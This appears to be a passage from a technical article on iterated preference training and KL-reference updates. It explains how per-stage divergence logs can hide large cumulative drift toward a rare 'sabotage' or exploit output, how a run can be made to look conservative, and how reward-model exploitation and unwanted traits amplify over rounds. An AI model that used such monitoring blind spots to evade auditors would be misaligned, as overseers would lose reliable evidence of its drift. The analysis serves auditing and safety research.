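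Suppose the first reference gives an unwanted output with probability 0.001, the flawed reward scores it 1 higher than every other output, and β = 1. Each stage then multiplies the odds of the unwanted output by e, about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the probability after k stages is

pₖ = 1 / (1 + 999 e^(−k)).

The probability is 0.27 percent after one stage and 13 percent after five. It passes 50 percent at the seventh stage and reaches 96 percent after ten. No stage makes any output more than 2.72 times as likely as it was under that stage's reference.

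Shu and colleagues use the same formula to explain how training can make a rare correct answer common. The formula gives a lower bound on the probability of a set of useful responses if they all outscore the rest by at least a fixed margin. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the high-scoring responses deserve their scores, so the bound applies equally to a rare exploit.

The equivalence applies only to the endpoint, and several stages can make that endpoint much easier to reach than one stage with a small β. In the example, 500 samples from the first reference have a 39 percent chance of including the unwanted output at least once. Drawing 100 samples at each of five stages, always from the current reference, raises that chance to over 99.9 percent. Shu and colleagues prove more generally that, for the same number of samples, updating the reference makes training more likely to find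 a rare high-reward response, provided that the first model can produce it at all. This condition almost always holds, because a language model gives practically every response some positive probability.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, consider this an advantage. With a fixed reference, a policy can come close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. If the developer keeps resetting the reference to the latest policy, the sequence approaches the maximum even with a strong penalty in every stage, and the strong penalty makes each stage easier to solve. Developers want this when the reward is correct, but when it is flawed, approaching its maximum is the outcome that quantilization was meant to prevent. A large β at each stage only increases the number of stages it takes. If the update rule instead keeps a share of the first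 model in every new reference, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), the sequence has a different limit because the total tilt stops growing.

Stages often have different rewards and coefficients. The same substitution then gives

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ + … + rₖ(y)/βₖ).

These tilts can cancel. Suppose a safety stage gives a harmful output a reward 3 lower than the alternatives at β = 1, which subtracts 3 from its log odds. Two later stages train for coding ability and happen to give it a reward 1 higher at β = 0.5, so each adds 2. The net change is +1, so the harmful output ends with about 2.7 times its original odds even though the safety stage worked as intended. Putting the safety stage last would give the same result, because the changes add up to the same total in any order.

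Reward errors can also partly cancel across stages if developers fit a new reward model before each stage and its errors are independent of the earlier ones. Over nine stages, the correct part of the summed reward grows ninefold, while the typical size of the summed error grows only threefold. An error that every reward model shares, such as a preference for confident answers, also grows ninefold.

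### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. An auditor therefore can't add up the divergences from each stage and assume that the divergence between the starting model and the final one is no larger than the sum.

Take an event, such as a particular kind of sabotage, with probability one in a million under π₀, one in a thousand under π₁ and one half under π₂. Apart from that, the policies keep all responses in the same proportions. Then

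KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = 0.001 log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006,

KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.76,

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.21.

The divergences of the individual stages add up to 2.77 nats, less than half the total divergence. The stage that made sabotage a thousand times more likely contributed only 0.006 nats.

To find the missing amount, write E₁ and E₂ for averages over responses from π₁ and π₂, and split the log ratio:

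KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = E₂[log(π₂/π₀)] = E₂[log(π₂/π₁)] + E₂[log(π₁/π₀)].

The first term on the right is KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The second has the same log ratio as KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) but averages it over the wrong policy's responses. Adding and subtracting KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = E₁[log(π₁/π₀)] gives

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + M,

where M = E₂[log(π₁/π₀)] − E₁[log(π₁/π₀)].

In the example, log(π₁/π₀) is 6.91 for sabotage and about −0.001 for everything else. This log ratio averages 0.006 under π₁ and 3.453 under π₂. M is the difference, 3.447, and the three terms add up to 6.21.

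M is positive when the second stage moves probability toward responses that the first stage had already made more likely. If the first stage reached its exact optimum with reward r₁ and coefficient β₁, then log(π₁/π₀) equals r₁/β₁ minus a constant. The constant cancels, leaving

M = (E₂[r₁] − E₁[r₁]) / β₁.

A developer can therefore estimate M by scoring the second policy's responses with the first stage's reward. If that reward rose during the second stage, the sum of the two divergences understates the total.

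The sum can also overstate the total divergence. Suppose two outputs start at 50 percent each, one stage applies a reward difference of 2 at β = 1, and the next applies the opposite difference. The stages have divergences of 0.33 and 0.43 nats, but the final policy is identical to the starting policy, so M is −0.76. With quantilizers, the KL divergences add exactly (M = 0) because log(Q₁/D) equals log(1/q₁) for every action that Q₁ keeps. This is a special property of hard cutoffs.

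Nor is there some weaker formula that bounds the total using the two stage divergences alone. Let the first stage raise an event's probability from ε to a small δ, with ε = exp(−1/δ). The divergence of this stage is at most δ log(δ/ε) = 1 + δ log δ, which is less than 1. Let the second stage raise the event to a = 1/log(1/δ). Its divergence is at most a log(a/δ), which is also less than 1. The total, however, is at least

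a log(1/ε) − log 2 = 1/(δ log(1/δ)) − log 2.

For δ = 0.001, that is 144 nats. As δ shrinks, it grows without limit, while each stage stays below 1 nat.

Such tiny starting probabilities are extreme, but the ten-stage example with β = 1 shows the same effect in a more ordinary form:

| Stage | Probability of unwanted output | KL from previous policy | Sum of stage KLs so far | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
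| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.122 | 0.28 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.029 | 0.48 | 6.43 |

The divergence within each stage is at most 0.13 nats, and the total over all ten stages is less than half a nat, but the final policy is 6.43 nats from the first reference. The per-stage divergence also falls after the seventh stage, because the unwanted output is dominant by then and its probability has less room to grow. Someone monitoring only the per-stage divergence could mistake this fall for a sign that the run is stabilizing.

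The small sum isn't an accident of the numbers. A stage could always leave the policy unchanged, which would incur no penalty and earn the old reward. The optimum does at least as well:

Eᵢ[r] − β KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ₋₁) ≥ Eᵢ₋₁[r],

and so KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ₋₁) ≤ (Eᵢ[r] − Eᵢ₋₁[r])/β.

Adding these inequalities over k stages cancels all the intermediate rewards:

Σ KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ₋₁) ≤ (Eₖ[r] − E₀[r])/β.

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the stage divergences add up to at most 1/β, however many stages there are. This holds even if the stages don't converge, provided that the reward stays the same and each stage ends with its objective no lower than at the start.

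A developer can thus raise β and reset the reference more often to make the recorded drift as small as they like, which makes the run look more conservative without changing the final policy. For example, splitting the same total tilt into 100 stages at β = 10 again ends with the unwanted output at 96 percent, but the stage divergences add up to only about 0.05 nats.

### What Rényi divergences can bound

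Some divergences do support a bound over several stages, at a price. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α(P ‖ R) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(y)^α R(y)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, written D_∞. Higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability rose most. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, uses these divergences to limit how much a single person's data can affect the output of a program, and includes a proof of a weak triangle inequality. For any s and t greater than 1 with 1/s + 1/t = 1,

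D_α(π₂ ‖ π₀) ≤ ((α − 1/s)/(α − 1)) D_(sα)(π₂ ‖ π₁) + D_(t(α−1/s))(π₁ ‖ π₀).

The proof inserts π₁ into the sum that defines the left side:

Σ π₂^α π₀^(1−α) = Σ (π₂^α / π₁^(α−1/s)) × (π₁^(α−1/s) / π₀^(α−1)).

Hölder's inequality bounds the sum of a product by the product of two separate sums, raised to the powers 1/s and 1/t:

≤ (Σ π₂^(sα) / π₁^(sα−1))^(1/s) × (Σ π₁^(tα−t/s) / π₀^(tα−t))^(1/t).

By the definition of the Rényi divergence, the first factor is exp((α − 1/s) D_(sα)(π₂ ‖ π₁)). The second factor has order t(α − 1/s). Since t/s + 1 = t, subtracting 1 from this order gives t(α − 1), so the factor is exp((α − 1) D_(t(α−1/s))(π₁ ‖ π₀)). Taking logs and dividing by α − 1 gives the inequality.

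With α = 2 and s = t = 2, it becomes

D₂(π₂ ‖ π₀) ≤ 1.5 D₄(π₂ ‖ π₁) + D₃(π₁ ‖ π₀).

For the sabotage example, D₄ in the second stage is 5.984 and D₃ in the first is 3.454. The bound is 12.430, and the true value is 12.429. The first stage contributes 3.454 to the bound, even though its KL divergence was only 0.006.

Mironov also gives an inequality that turns the result into a limit on the probability of any event A:

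π₂(A) ≤ (exp(D_α(π₂ ‖ π₀)) π₀(A))^((α−1)/α).

If the starting probability is one in a million, the two-stage bound of 12.430 limits the probability of sabotage under π₂ to 50.01 percent. The true probability is 50 percent, so the bound is nearly tight here, though it will usually be looser.

At infinite order the inequality is simply

D_∞(π₂ ‖ π₀) ≤ D_∞(π₂ ‖ π₁) + D_∞(π₁ ‖ π₀),

which is the product rule in logarithmic form. There is a useful mixed version for KL divergence too, because E₂[log(π₁/π₀)] can't exceed the largest value of the log ratio:

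KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) ≤ KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + D_∞(π₁ ‖ π₀).

In the example, this gives 2.76 + 6.91 = 9.67 nats, above the true value of 6.21. A KL measurement is enough for the last stage, but every earlier stage needs a cap on its density ratios.

For finite orders, a bound on the total divergence requires bounds of higher order on the individual stages. With s = t = 2 at each split, a bound of order 2 over two stages requires order 3 for the first stage. Over three stages it requires order 5, and over ten stages order 513, which for practical purposes is the largest density ratio again. High-order divergences are also hard to estimate from samples. In the first stage of the example, sabotage accounts for nearly all of D₃ but only one in a thousand responses from π₁, so a batch of 500 responses would contain no sabotage 61 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be near zero.

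The guarantee also depends on the starting probability. In Mironov's example, with an order-10 divergence of 0.1, an event's probability can rise from 50 percent to at most 58.6 percent, while a one-in-a-million event can become more than four times as likely. He notes that deciding whether such an increase is tolerable requires first estimating the baseline risk. A quantilizer requires the same estimate, because its bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost.

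Mironov's work also contains a rule under which divergences add, but it applies to a program that releases several outputs about the same data. Similarly, the KL divergence between two language models over whole responses equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Neither rule applies to a chain of models in which each one serves as the reference for the next.

### Real training stages

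The formulas for tilts assume that every stage reaches its optimum, but real stages stop earlier. To see what happens then, let πᵢ be the actual policy after stage i and define its error as

eᵢ(y) = log πᵢ(y) − log πᵢ₋₁(y) − r(y)/β.

Summing over the stages cancels the intermediate policies, and so, without any further assumption,

πₖ(y) = π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β + e₁(y) + … + eₖ(y)).

Optimization errors in each stage act like extra rewards. If each stage covers only half the distance to its optimum in log probability, the policy after ten stages ends up where five exact stages would have put it, and the β/k formula overestimates the drift. If the optimizer is consistently biased toward some kind of output, the bias accumulates even though no stage rewards it. A bias of 0.3 nats per stage multiplies the odds of that kind of output by about 20 after ten stages.

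A policy can come close to the optimum and still produce a rare output much more often than the optimal policy would. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states that a policy's objective falls short of the optimum by β KL(π ‖ π_opt). In the ten-stage example, where β = 1, a first stage that falls short by 0.01 has a divergence of 0.01 nats from its optimum. That still allows the unwanted output a probability of 1.3 percent, nearly five times the predicted 0.27 percent, and the next stage would start from this higher probability. With β = 0.05, the same shortfall allows a divergence of 0.2 nats.

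The β/k rule thus describes where repeated training leads if each stage runs long enough. In practice, two procedures with the same theoretical endpoint can produce different models, as Ackermann and colleagues found when they compared resets with a lower β. The product rule for density ratios applies to any sequence of models, converged or not, as long as the largest ratio in each stage is known.

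Stages also use different prompts. A coding stage measures and penalizes drift only on coding prompts, but it changes the same weights that produce medical advice, so the model can drift on medical prompts without this being logged or penalized. Even for the prompts that a stage does use, the logged KL is an average. If the probability of a particular response to one prompt in a thousand rises from 0.001 to 1, the divergence on that prompt is 6.9 nats, but it adds only 0.007 nats to the average.

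An auditor with a per-stage KL log can still learn something from it. A sudden jump can reveal an unstable run. If the auditor also knows the probability of a specific bad event under the first model, the log limits how high that probability can go, because grouping responses into "bad" and "not bad" never increases the KL divergence. If p is the event's probability before a stage and x its probability afterward,

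x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ₋₁).

The auditor can solve this for the largest possible x, use the answer as p for the next stage, and repeat. But the limit rises quickly. If the event's probability starts at 0.1 percent, a stage with a divergence of 0.12 nats could raise it to 4.3 percent, and three more such stages could raise it to 17, 38 and then 62 percent. The calculation also requires the true divergence on the prompt in question, but the log contains a sampled average over many prompts.

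Keeping the first model and measuring KL(πₖ ‖ π₀) directly is far more informative. This takes the same computation that each stage already performs for its own reference. In the ten-stage example, the direct measurement would be 6.43 nats, while the logged values add up to only 0.48. Because it is still an average, it would be only 0.51 nats after five stages, even though the unwanted output would already be 129 times as likely as at the start. If the auditor can name and detect a harm, counting how often it occurs in a large sample is more direct than measuring any divergence.

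The choice of π₀ matters as much as the measurement. A comparison that starts at the SFT model omits supervised fine-tuning, whose density ratios multiply with those of every later stage.

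## Replacing the reference between rounds of preference training

DPO trains a policy on comparisons between responses that an earlier model wrote. As the policy improves, it stops producing responses like those, and the comparisons become less informative about its current behavior. Many developers therefore run preference training in rounds, with fresh responses each time. After each round, they either copy the new policy into the reference or keep the old reference.

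### The procedure and the choices in published methods

In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes several responses to each prompt. A labeler then picks a better and a worse one. The labeler can be a person, a reward model, an answer key or the current model itself. DPO trains a new model on these pairs, normally starting from the current model's weights, and the new model writes the responses for the next round.

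The model from one round can be used in the next to generate the responses, to provide the starting weights and to serve as the reference. A developer can make each of these choices separately, but most published methods change them together, so their results rarely isolate the effect of the reference.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the previous round's model as the reference. Starting with Llama-2-70B-chat, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They added a term to the DPO loss to directly raise the probability of the correct solutions. Test accuracy rose from 55.6 percent to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 percent over four rounds. A single round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8 percent, so extra data alone doesn't account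 for the second round's gain. The new samples, new starting weights or new reference could each explain the difference.

In Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B scored its own responses from 0 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a preference pair. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9 percent before DPO to 15.4 percent after one round and 20.4 percent after two. The paper's list of models gives the starting weights and data for each round but not the reference. Pang and colleagues list three differences between their method and self-rewarding training, and the reference isn't one of them, so self-rewarding training probably uses the preceding model as its reference too.

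*sDPO* (2024) splits an existing preference dataset into chunks and trains on them in turn, without generating new responses. The first reference is the SFT model, and after that the model trained on the previous chunk is both the starting point and the reference. *AIPO* (2024) updates both the reference and the model that writes the responses in every round. This improved results but also made the policy exploit the labeler's preference for long answers.

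Some self-play methods treat preference training as a game between policies and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) note in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that the objectives of these methods also imply a moving reference. At least one such method, however, keeps a share of the first model in every reference.

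### The zero point of the implicit reward

In reinforcement learning with a reward model, replacing the reference moves the penalty but leaves every response's reward as it was. DPO's reward instead comes from solving the formula for the optimal policy for r, which gives

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. This is the implicit reward. For a pair with preferred response w and rejected response l, the DPO loss is

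−log σ(m), where m = r̂(x, w) − r̂(x, l) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

If the policy equals its reference, the implicit reward is zero for every response. The margin m is then zero and the loss is log 2, the same as for a 50/50 guess, even if the policy is a thousand times more likely to write w than l. Copying the policy into the reference doesn't change the policy's behavior, but it makes further training increase the probability of w relative to l again, even for preferences the policy has already learned.

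Replacing the reference also changes the policy that minimizes the loss. Suppose 88 percent of people prefer w to l, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy's log odds between w and l exceed the reference's by 20. If the reference starts at even odds, the target log odds are 20. If the trained policy then becomes the reference and people's preferences stay the same, the target rises to 40. With the original reference, the target would stay at 20 in the second round. If each round reached its optimum on the same preferences, k rounds would be equivalent to one round from the original reference at β/k.

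Real datasets often contain just one label per pair. The DPO loss then has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it, and only the shrinking gradient slows the policy down. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, has a finite target: its loss is lowest when the policy's log odds exceed the reference's by 1/(2β), or 50 nats at β = 0.01. Each new reference adds another 50 nats to the target.

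A moving reference can help by renewing the training signal, which can fade too early when a fixed reference gives the preferred response a very low probability. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) updates the reference to avoid this problem when training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. A developer who keeps the first model can still recover the total implicit reward over k rounds, β log(πₖ/π₀), because the intermediate policies cancel in the sum.

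*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses DPO's implicit reward to label new pairs. The reference must be older than the policy, because every response would get the same reward if the two were the same model.

The choice matters even more when the reward depends on the current model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes training in which the reward is the model's own log probability for a response. If the same model is also the reference, the optimum of the next round is

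πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ exp(log πₜ / β) = πₜ^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 2 and the reference replaced after every round, each round raises the model's probabilities to the power 1.5 and rescales them. If the first model gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the favored answer reaches 96 percent after five rounds and continues toward 100. If the first model remains the reference, the total exponent on its probabilities approaches 2, and the favored answer never exceeds 69 percent. A fixed reference keeps the favored answer below such a limit only when β is above 1. At smaller values, the favored answer approaches 100 percent with either method, but more slowly with the fixed reference. Both methods favor the same answer whether or not it is correct.

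### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski's team also replaced the reference within a single run on a fixed dataset. Their method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), dates from 2024 and has two versions. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ training steps. The soft update mixes the weights of the two models after every step:

reference ← α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

The aim was to prevent a known side effect of DPO. Training often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, with the rejected one falling faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has rated.

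Their explanation for why this persists starts from the gradient of the loss for one pair:

−β σ(−m) ∇[log π(w|x) − log π(l|x)].

The second derivative of the loss, which measures its curvature, has two terms with weights σ(−m) and σ(−m)σ(m), where m is the margin. As m grows from 0 to 5, these weights fall from 0.5 and 0.25 to about 0.007 each, leaving the loss nearly flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that this makes it hard for a policy to recover once it has begun to lose probability to unrated responses. A hard update sets m back to zero and restores the curvature.

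This explains why training speeds up again after an update, but not why the recovered probability should go to good responses. The reference appears in the gradient only inside σ(−m), so it determines how strongly each pair affects the policy but not in which direction. An update gives pairs that the policy has already learned the same weight as pairs it hasn't.

The team tested the idea on a tiny recurrent network with nine possible output sequences and one preference pair. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced their probability. But with only one pair and small enough gradient steps, all three methods would follow the same training path at different speeds, so this result may only mean that TR-DPO got further along it.

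For the main comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraChat dataset and then trained it on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They applied the same updates to IPO and to KTO, a training objective that weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. The table gives length-corrected percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model scored 8.5.

| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update (α = 0.8) | Hard update (τ = 32) |
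|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

DPO also improved on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 15.9 to 21.3 percent with soft updates and to 20.2 percent with hard ones. The gains were smaller for Llama-3-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates, and the hard update made no difference on Arena-Hard. The fixed-reference scores came from an earlier paper whose setup the team had replicated, so small differences between the runs could affect the comparison. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks, the three DPO versions of the base model averaged between 71.1 and 71.3 percent, so the updates raised scores from the GPT-4 judge without a similar improvement in knowledge or reasoning.

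Results with the older Pythia models were mixed. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates in 42.4 percent of comparisons and the DPO version in 32.4 percent, with the rest tied. At 6.9 billion parameters, soft updates lost to DPO on both dialogue and summarization. At 12 billion, both kinds of update won on dialogue and lost on summarization.

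The best update interval also varied widely. On the dialogue data, τ = 512 did well and replaced the reference only twice, since one pass takes about 1,256 steps at the batch size of 128. With τ = 64, which means 19 replacements, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0 to 29.6 percent. For Llama 3, the best interval was 32, which means 14 replacements in a pass of about 478 steps. Values of τ below 16 and an α of 0.9 made training unstable.

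With the α values that worked best, the soft update barely anchors the policy. If the weights move by the same amount at every step, the reference trails the policy by (1 − α)/α steps, which is two-thirds of a step at α = 0.6 and a quarter at α = 0.8. The margin stays near zero throughout the run, so the gradient hardly shrinks. The learning rate and the number of steps, rather than the reference, limit the drift.

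TR-DPO tends to move the policy further from the SFT model. On the dialogue task, it received higher ratings than DPO at the same large KL divergence from that model, and its ratings peaked at a larger divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the SFT model isn't bad in itself if the metrics improve. This is reasonable if the SFT model is only a convenient starting point. But if a safety argument depends on staying close to that model, moving away requires independent evidence that the new policy is safe, and their jailbreak tests don't provide it. One attack succeeded on every prompt against every model they tested, and the other succeeded at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the reference was updated.

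### Noisy labels and unstable preferences

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) examined what happens when some labels are wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, copying the policy into the reference after each. They labeled the pairs with a larger reward model, then reversed a random share of the labels. With no reversals, the win rate against the SFT model rose from 58.2 to 62.0 and then 63.9 percent. With 10 percent of the labels reversed, it rose from 56.8 to 61.5 and then fell to 59.7 percent.

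They attribute the fall to errors that pass from each policy into the next reference. However, with 10 percent of labels reversed, the better response still wins nine times out of ten on average, so the policy should still prefer it. More likely, the policy fits individual wrong labels, and the next reference preserves the result. At a reversal rate of 70 percent, where the win rate fell to 42.8 by the third round, most labels favored the worse response, so successful training would lower the win rate.

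Their remedy is to use a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far as the next reference. They learn the coefficients with an objective that rewards mixtures for giving preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones and for not relying on a single checkpoint. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the third-round win rate rose to 68.4 percent, compared with 63.7 for a plain average. With no reversals it reached 70.8, well above the 63.9 from copying, so the method does more than protect against label noise. They didn't test an iterative run that kept the SFT model as its reference, which would have shown whether the benefit comes from using older policies or from how the method combines them.

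Even with perfect labels, making the latest policy the reference each round may not lead to a sensible policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of iterative IPO in which each round reaches its optimum. When the latest policy is always the reference, all the probability eventually goes to the top response if people's preferences form a strong, consistent ranking, but the policy can oscillate forever if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Mixing a large enough share of a fixed model into each reference stops the oscillation when the other updates are mild, although the policy can still become very concentrated. Simulations using preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt showed the same pattern, but the team didn't train any language models.

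### Where each round starts

The reference and the starting weights are easier to tell apart in iterated RLHF, which trains a new reward model in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds with Pythia-410M in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy generated responses to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with seven billion parameters labeled them in place of people. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with PPO. They used the larger model's score, the "gold" reward, as the measure of true quality.

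Starting every round from the SFT model was the most robust choice, especially when the reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The gap between the learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round, although gains slowed after the third. However, every round has to repeat the policy optimization from the beginning, which limits how far the policy can improve. Some progress still carries over, because the comparisons include the latest policy's mistakes and the next reward model can learn to penalize them.

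Starting each round from the last policy carries over the effects of earlier optimization, including the damage. A policy trained this way exploited errors in the reward model early on, did so again in the second round and never recovered. Its outputs became less varied, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted from the SFT model, using the same method of combining preference data, improved in every round.

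The third option starts each round partway between the previous starting point and the policy that it produced:

next start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × trained policy.

At η = 1, interpolation is the same as starting from the last policy. It improved steadily and benefited from a larger reward model, but after four rounds it still performed worse than restarting from the SFT model. It also couldn't correct runs that had gone badly wrong early. Wolf and colleagues expect that it might catch up if given more rounds, but they didn't test this.

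With interpolation, the new starting model also becomes the reference for the KL penalty, so this experiment changes both together. But the penalty was so weak that the starting weights probably mattered far more. The first round's gold reward collapsed at a drift of around 200 nats, where a coefficient of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.02 from the reward. The result is good evidence for restarting from an undamaged model, but little evidence of how well a stronger penalty toward that model would work.

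Restarting can also prevent an unwanted trait from growing. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then ran repeated cycles of DPO. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous model, these two traits grew stronger under most settings, sometimes to an extreme, though a judge model still rated most of the superstitious outputs as coherent. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

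The reference in these experiments was always the model that started the cycle. Theory suggests that this choice contributed little by itself. If preferred responses come from the latest model and rejected ones from the original, the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. At the exact optimum, DPO would multiply that log ratio by 1 + 1/β with the latest model as the reference and by 1/β with the original. At β = 0.1, one of the values Roe and colleagues used, these factors are 11 and 10, so traits should grow rapidly with either reference. Restarting therefore probably worked because each cycle was too short to reach its optimum from the original weights. Isolating the reference's effect would require carrying the weights forward while keeping the original model as the reference, which neither Wolf's team nor Roe's did.

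## Moving averages and mixtures as references

A reference can be an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights, which follows the policy gradually, or a mixture of the current policy and the first model. These are alternatives to keeping the reference fixed or changing it all at once. Both contain some of the first model early in training, but the EMA gradually loses it, while the mixture can keep it permanently.

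### How far an average trails the policy

After each training step, an EMA anchor's weights move a fraction α of the way toward the policy's, as in TR-DPO's soft update. TR-DPO uses an α so large that the anchor nearly matches the policy, whereas with α around 0.01 the anchor lags much further behind.

If the policy's weights move by the same amount v at every update, the gap d between policy and anchor follows d ← (1 − α)d + v and settles at v/α. The anchor therefore trails the policy by about 1/α updates, or 100 updates at α = 0.01. After n updates, the first checkpoint makes up (1 − α)^n of the average. At the same α, that is 37 percent after 100 updates and 0.7 percent after 500.

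Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out how the gap changes when the KL penalty also acts on the policy. For small gaps the divergence is about ½Fd², where F measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change in the weights. With learning rate s and a constant reward gradient g, the gap along one direction follows

d ← (1 − α − sβF)d + sg,

and settles at d = sg/(α + sβF). The anchor then moves by αd per step, and the policy moves at the same speed:

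speed = αsg/(α + sβF).

Without a penalty, the policy would move at speed sg. The penalty reduces this speed by a constant factor if the anchor moves. With a fixed anchor (α = 0), the speed falls to zero and the policy stops at a distance g/(βF) from the anchor.

Suppose sg = 1 and sβF = 0.04. A policy with a fixed anchor stops 25 units from its starting point. With an EMA anchor at α = 0.01, the gap never exceeds 20 units, but the policy is 216 units from its starting point after 1,000 steps and 2,016 after 10,000. A chart of its divergence from the anchor would be flat for almost the whole run. With β ten times larger, the policy is still 246 units from its starting point after 10,000 steps, compared with 2.5 for a fixed anchor. In a real run, the gradient shrinks as the reward approaches its maximum, which may stop the policy even though the penalty doesn't.

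### Averaging weights and mixing probabilities

Averaging two models' weights produces a third network, under which an output that is rare in both models could be common. A mixture of their probabilities is easier to reason about, whether it is geometric, as with several references, or arithmetic (an ordinary weighted average).

If a network's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, change linearly with its weights, then averaging the weights of several models also averages their logits. This is equivalent to taking a geometric mixture of their next-token probabilities. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear approximation of this kind, justified partly by how little fine-tuning changes the weights. It treats the result as an arithmetic mixture, which is close to the geometric one only if the models assign nearly the same probabilities.

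If the anchor averages log probabilities and the policy always reaches the optimum for its current anchor, the two differ by r/β in log probability, plus a constant. Each update moves the anchor by a fraction α of that difference, so after n updates

π ∝ π₀ exp((1 + nα) r/β).

At α = 0.01, a hundred updates add as much reward tilt as one hard reset. At β = 1, the probability of the unwanted output from the earlier ten-stage example therefore reaches 96 percent after 900 updates, even though the policy's divergence from its anchor never exceeds 0.13 nats.

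### Keeping a permanent share of the first model

Now let every new reference be a geometric mixture that gives the first model a share λ:

π_ref ∝ π₀^λ π^(1−λ).

The optimum for this reference is

π_new ∝ π₀^λ π^(1−λ) exp(r/β).

Training stops changing the policy when π_new equals π. Taking logs gives

log π = λ log π₀ + (1 − λ) log π + r/β + constant.

Moving the log π terms to one side and dividing by λ gives

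π ∝ π₀ exp(r/(λβ)).

This is the optimum of an ordinary run with the first model as a fixed reference and a KL coefficient of λβ. Each round multiplies the remaining difference in log odds by 1 − λ, so the policy converges to this point from any start. With λ = 0, the reference is the latest policy, and the tilt grows without limit as before.

The formula for several references explains the result. Up to a constant, a penalty toward the mixture equals λβ KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the first model, plus (1 − λ)β times the divergence from the latest copy of the policy. Once the policy stops changing, the second term is zero, leaving only a penalty of strength λβ toward the first model.

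The tether limits how far the policy can move, but that limit can be loose. The table shows the final probability of the example's unwanted output at β = 1, for geometric and arithmetic mixtures.

| Share of first model, λ | Remaining tether, λβ | Limit with geometric mixture | Limit with arithmetic mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.9% | 85% |
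| 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 94% |

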